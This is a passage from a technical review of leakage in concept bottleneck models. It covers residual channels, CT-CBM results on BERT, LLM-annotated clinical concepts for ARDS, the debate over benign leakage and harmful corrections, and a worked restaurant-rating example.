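The last term, r(x), is a residual channel that reads the network's representation of the whole input. When concepts and predictions are trained together, a network with too few useful concepts can improve its predictions by leaking label information into the concept scores. The residual channel can carry that information instead.

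The residual channel is older than its best-known use in text classification. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) credits it to Mahinpei and colleagues in 2021. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) also credits earlier work. Its system, CT-CBM, uses the channel only during development. CT-CBM starts with a small set of concepts that covers at least 99% of the training texts, then trains one classifier with the channel and one without. If the classifier without the channel falls more than about 5% short of the other, the system adds concepts and trains both again. Once the gap is small enough, it discards the channel, so the finished classifier uses only the concepts.

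The following results are for classifiers built on BERT. The rival methods are those of Tan and colleagues and of Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Task | BERT without concepts | CT-CBM | Concepts in CT-CBM | Concepts in rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 41 |
| DBpedia categories | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 63 |
| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 78 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 57 |
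| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 68 |

CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately than the rival methods on all five tasks, and correcting its concept scores raised accuracy by just over one point on news topics and film genres. Bhan and colleagues measured accuracy, concept detection and the number of concepts, none of which shows whether the scores leak.

Several of the same researchers later measured leakage in a version of CT-CBM built on CLIP. Moreau and colleagues report that its concepts-task leakage scores averaged 0.244 for news topics, 0.448 for DBpedia and 0.377 for news with pictures. Their own system, with the penalty, scored 0.003 to 0.005. Correcting concept scores made the CLIP version less accurate on the news with pictures. These results may not apply to the original CT-CBM, which used other networks and yes/no concept labels, but they are a serious warning. The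 stopping rule could be part of the problem, because it rewards concept scores that predict the label without help from the channel, and leaky scores do that well.

A different drawback of keeping the channel in the finished classifier is that nobody can read it. If the concepts in a restaurant review add up to 3 stars and the channel adds another 1.2, the user gets no reason for the extra 1.2 stars. The channel can also duplicate the concepts, as *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out. If it has also picked up the praise for the waiter, a user who corrects the service score from good to bad changes only one of the two places where service affects the rating. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes modeling the concepts and the channel jointly, so that a correction to one carries over to the other.

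Adding a channel also doesn't make a concept score depend on the right evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found in a test on artificial images that concept scores still responded strongly to irrelevant parts of the input with a channel added.

The channel helps even less when the annotator is a language model that answers questions directly. The annotator is not trained together with the label predictor, so training does not push it to encode extra information in its scores. The label predictor may rely less on leaky scores if the channel carries the same information more clearly, but the channel does not change the scores that a user reads.

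### Concepts from clinical notes

A developer can also fill the gap with more named concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* does this for acute respiratory distress syndrome and argues that concepts from clinical notes reduce leakage. The researchers started with a bottleneck based on measurements, such as laboratory values and time on a ventilator, for 1,953 intensive-care patients. Llama 3 then used the patients' notes to answer yes/no questions, such as whether a patient had pneumonia, heart failure or signs of disease in both lungs. Adding these answers corrected 78% of the cases that the original classifier had missed and 29% of its false alarms, but also caused some new false alarms.

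The clinician who assigned the labels did so by reading the patients' notes, radiology reports and heart scans. This weakens the argument for less leakage, which is that concepts from the notes should be less closely tied to the label because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling. The researchers also chose discharge summaries partly because these contain the final diagnoses, and one of the questions they asked Llama was whether the patient had ARDS, which is the task itself.

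The answer to that question can decide a prediction. In one of the paper's case studies, the original classifier correctly ruled out ARDS, but Llama labeled the notes as showing ARDS, and the new classifier then predicted it. Changing that one answer restored the correct prediction. The researchers present this as an advantage of a classifier whose concepts people can edit. It is an advantage, but the concept that changed the prediction also restates the label.

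Apart from leakage scores in an appendix, the researchers offer two main pieces of evidence that leakage fell. First, the mutual information between the predictions and the true labels almost tripled. This shows that the classifier became more accurate, but not that leakage fell, because copying the diagnosis from the discharge summary could also raise this figure. Second, the new classifier predicted the measurement-based concepts about breathing with less error. This improves those scores but doesn't show whether Llama's answers leak the diagnosis.

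Other clinical systems remove the diagnosis first. *VeriDx* uses a model to check whether the patient description states the confirmed diagnosis, and deletes the phrase if it does. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) cuts each discharge note at the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis" and keeps only certain earlier sections. These include the summary of the hospital stay, where a doctor may well name the disease, so cutting by headings alone is unlikely to be enough.

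A stricter version for ARDS would drop the question about ARDS, remove any mention of the diagnosis from the notes and keep the findings that support it. If the notes still improved the predictions as much as before, it would be much easier to credit the gain to pneumonia, heart failure and the other named concepts.

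## Whether some leakage should be kept

Designs that limit leakage often lower accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage should be kept. The argument is about networks trained to produce concept scores, and only part of it applies to a language model that answers questions.

### The case for leakage

The argument for keeping some leakage starts from incomplete concept sets, where the input contains information about the label that the true concepts lack (I(Y;X|C) > 0). For example, a classifier will struggle to recognise reptiles if its concepts don't include scales. Espinosa Zarlenga expects most real concept sets to be incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. Automatically generated concept lists have the same problem, since classifiers built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

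A classifier that uses only an incomplete set of concepts loses accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues removed 8 of the 18 concepts for a set of skin-lesion images, the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts fell from 99.9% to 84.0%.

Networks tend to make up for such losses by leaking. Parisini and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets with weak, medium and strong emphasis on the concepts, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons they found more leakage when the concept set was incomplete. They also cite earlier results for concept embedding models, which identified birds about as well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

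The two papers draw opposite conclusions from this. Parisini and colleagues say that if nobody can supply more labelled concepts, the task is "not amenable to a concept-based approach given the dataset at hand". Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the leakage, as long as people can still improve the predictions by correcting the concepts.

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga divides the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a remainder Rᵢ that stays the same. Leakage is benign if two conditions approximately hold:

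- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainders together contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. The subscript −i means every concept except i.

In a restaurant-review classifier with benign leakage, the service score would reflect the service, and other numbers would capture whatever the concept list omits, such as a reviewer's delight at a surprise birthday cake.

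Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training, which is the classifier's prediction error after every concept score is set to its true value. Minimising this loss encourages the network to store information missing from the concepts where corrections don't erase it.

The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. It compared a strict bottleneck, whose label predictor learned from the true concepts, with a hybrid that had 500 extra unnamed numbers and the intervention loss:

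| | Strict bottleneck | Hybrid with intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score is higher when the concept is present (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Correcting the hybrid's concepts raised its accuracy further, but barely changed the accuracy of a similar hybrid trained without the intervention loss. Espinosa Zarlenga also made an ordinary network respond to corrections by applying the intervention loss to 22 of its neurons, with no other training on the concepts. Those neurons then tracked their assigned concepts with an AUC of 80.8%.

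However, these corrections were unusually informative because the labels were assigned by species, so each correction helped the classifier identify the species. Someone who corrects a service score after reading a review has no such information about the star rating.

### The objection about corrections

Almudévar and colleagues warn that changing a leaky score may also change "other unintended information" stored in it. In their experiments, the error of standard concept bottlenecks sometimes rose as they corrected more concepts. Parisini and colleagues make the same point with the example of a doctor who corrects a tumour grade.

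Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this happens only in some leaky models, and that the intervention loss can repair many of them. The bird experiment supports this reply, but good results after corrections don't prove that the concepts represent what they are named for. A concept embedding model has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector matching the truth had become more informative about the task label than the other. A correction can then improve the prediction partly because it selects the more informative vector.

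Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, pose a more serious challenge in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large damage even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Their construction can be illustrated with restaurant ratings. Good food is worth 1 point and good atmosphere 3, but only food is a named concept. A hidden channel stores whether the food score and the atmosphere are the same or different, and the label predictor combines this with the food score to infer the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere is good and the food is bad, so the true rating is 3, but the model scores the food as good. The channel stores "same", and the prediction is 4. If someone then correctly changes the food score to bad, the channel still holds "same",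 so the label predictor infers that the atmosphere is bad too and predicts 0, which increases the error from 1 point to 3.

The label predictor in this construction had no training on corrected scores, and Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections. The experiments in the same paper are more troubling because they test the recommended training. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average prediction loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point along the way, and few users would check all 50 concepts.

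The increases were small. At the worst point, the loss averaged 0.0054 above its starting value, whereas full correction raised it by 0.0198 in classifiers trained without the intervention loss. Verghese and colleagues reduced the 0.0054 to 0.0004 by adding a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes a prediction worse. Accuracy stayed at about 78%, but 51.4% of the orders still included a harmful point.

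*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds the intervention loss to its joint model of concepts and channel. Such a model could prevent the failure in the restaurant example, where the channel still encoded the old food score.

### The objection about explanations

Parisini and colleagues write that with leakage, "the reasoning of the model thus becomes effectively obscure to human overseers". Espinosa Zarlenga answers that such claims are hard to test without an agreed definition of interpretability, and that the hybrid does well on the usual proxy measures. Its concept scores are about as accurate as the strict bottleneck's. On average, 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the strict bottleneck's top five. The overlap was 4.45 between two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points, but only 2.01 between a strict bottleneck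 and a hybrid trained without the intervention loss.

This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict bottleneck. It doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute together, but the accuracy gap of 26 percentage points suggests that they contribute a lot. Parisini and colleagues do define an interpretable model as one whose output can be traced uniquely to the levels of meaningful concepts, and the hybrid doesn't meet that definition.

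Espinosa Zarlenga's better reply is that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no classifier can provide a full one when the concept set is incomplete. That is true of explanations of the outcome, but hard scores can fully explain a strict bottleneck's own prediction, even a poor one. An auditor may need that explanation, while a user who mainly wants the right species would reasonably choose the hybrid.

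### The objection about safety

Parisini and colleagues write that a leaky model may be "unsafe for critical decision-making applications", and they cite work in which leakage made it easier to plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's predictions. Leakage could also hide a shortcut the model has learned, such as relying on a hospital's label on an x-ray, inside a concept score.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts these concerns as legitimate but replies that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is a fair account of where shortcuts come from, but a concept bottleneck adds its own risk. A doctor who sees "bone spur: present" has more reason to trust the prediction than one who sees no explanation, and that trust is misplaced if the score really reflects the hospital's label.

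### When the annotator is a fixed language model

Espinosa Zarlenga writes that concept classifiers built on foundation models are "precisely the regime where our argument for benign leakage applies most strongly", because their concept lists are incomplete. Incomplete lists are a reason to want extra information, but the remedy requires training the part of the system that produces the scores. This can work for a smaller network that imitates a language model's answers, but someone who prompts GPT-4 or Claude for every input usually can't retrain the model.

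There is also no separate channel for benign leakage if the annotator gives one number per concept and the label predictor receives nothing else. Correcting every score then replaces the predictor's entire input, leaving no remainder R. I(Y;R|C) is therefore zero, and sufficiency can hold only if I(Y;X|C) is also close to zero. By the paper's definition, leakage in such a system can be benign only if the concepts are already complete, in which case it is unnecessary.

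In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, which used animal photographs and only 9 of 85 concepts, a bottleneck with one score per concept, trained with the intervention loss, was more accurate than a strict bottleneck before any corrections. Correcting its concepts then lowered its accuracy, because each correction overwrote leaked information.

A developer can still add a separate channel for the missing information and train only that channel and the label predictor. The extra penalty of Verghese and colleagues suits this approach because it leaves the concept scores unchanged and adjusts only the steps after them. Both losses require trusted concept labels for the training texts, and developers often use a language model to avoid collecting those labels.

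### Correcting one service score

A constructed example shows what can happen when a person corrects a leaky score. Each restaurant's rating starts at 3 stars. Good service adds 0.3 and bad service subtracts 0.3, while the rest of the visit adds 1.2 if good and subtracts 1.2 if bad. Service and the rest of the visit are each good half of the time, independently of each other. Service is the only concept, scored +1 for good and −1 for bad. Half of the time the annotator scores service correctly, and the other half it copies the reviewer's overall verdict, which always matches the rest of the visit.

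A regression on these scores gives service a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.75. Changing the score from good to bad therefore lowers the prediction by 1.5 stars, although the real difference between good and bad service is 0.6 stars.

Now take a reviewer who loved everything except a rude waiter and gave 3.9 stars. The annotator copied the verdict and scored the service as good, and a person corrects it to bad:

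| How the label predictor was fitted | Prediction before | Prediction after | Average squared error, no corrections | Average squared error, all scores corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the annotator's scores | 3.75 | 2.25 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| To the true service | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.17 | 1.44 |
| To the true service and the overall verdict | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last two columns cover all reviews. In the first row, the correction is accurate but moves the prediction from nearly right to 1.65 stars too low. Correcting every review would make this classifier worse than one that always predicts 3 stars, which has an error of 1.53.

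Fitting the label predictor to the true service makes the prediction move by the right amount. Corrections still raise the average error, because they remove the copied verdict and nothing replaces it. In the last row, the verdict has its own score, and corrections then reduce the average error. This is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, and it lets the user see how much of the prediction comes from the verdict. Usually a lot of it does, so the explanation is accurate but not very informative.

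People will often find errors to correct in a language model's concept scores. Tan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's answers about service were right 78.7% of the time on the *CEBaB* restaurant reviews. Soft scores also complicate correction, because a person's "bad" may be more extreme than any score used to train the label predictor. Almudévar and colleagues describe image classifiers that avoid this by setting a corrected concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual scores.

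Correcting a leaky score can also help. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a Text Bottleneck Model that predicted 5 stars for a 4-star review. The diner praised the food, service and staff but found the music a little loud. The prediction relied too heavily on the score for "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned, and reducing that score gave the correct rating. But Shen and colleagues had people correct only reviews that the classifier had got wrong, so the test couldn't show how often a correction would make a correct prediction wrong. A developer should test corrections on both kinds of review before letting users edit scores.

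### What the scores are for

Someone who wants only accurate predictions loses little from leakage and may gain from it. In the example, the leaky scores reduce the average squared error to 0.97, from 1.44, the lowest achievable with the true service scores. Debole and colleagues note that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. But a developer with no use for the concepts could skip scoring them and ask the language model for the rating directly.

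Leakage matters more to someone who needs the reason for a particular prediction. If a diner complains only about prices, and the classifier correctly labels the review negative but gives "bad service" as the reason, the restaurant owner may wrongly blame an employee.

Leakage does the most damage when people treat the weights as findings about what drives the outcome. The owner would conclude from the weight of 0.75 that good service instead of bad is worth 1.5 stars, and might spend far too much on staff training. Adding the overall verdict as a second score doesn't solve this if the regression still uses the annotator's service scores, because the weight of service then falls to 0.2, or a difference of 0.4 stars, which is too low. Collecting more reviews would only make either wrong estimate more precise. The owner needs trusted service labels for at least a sample of the reviews, and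 a regression that uses them.
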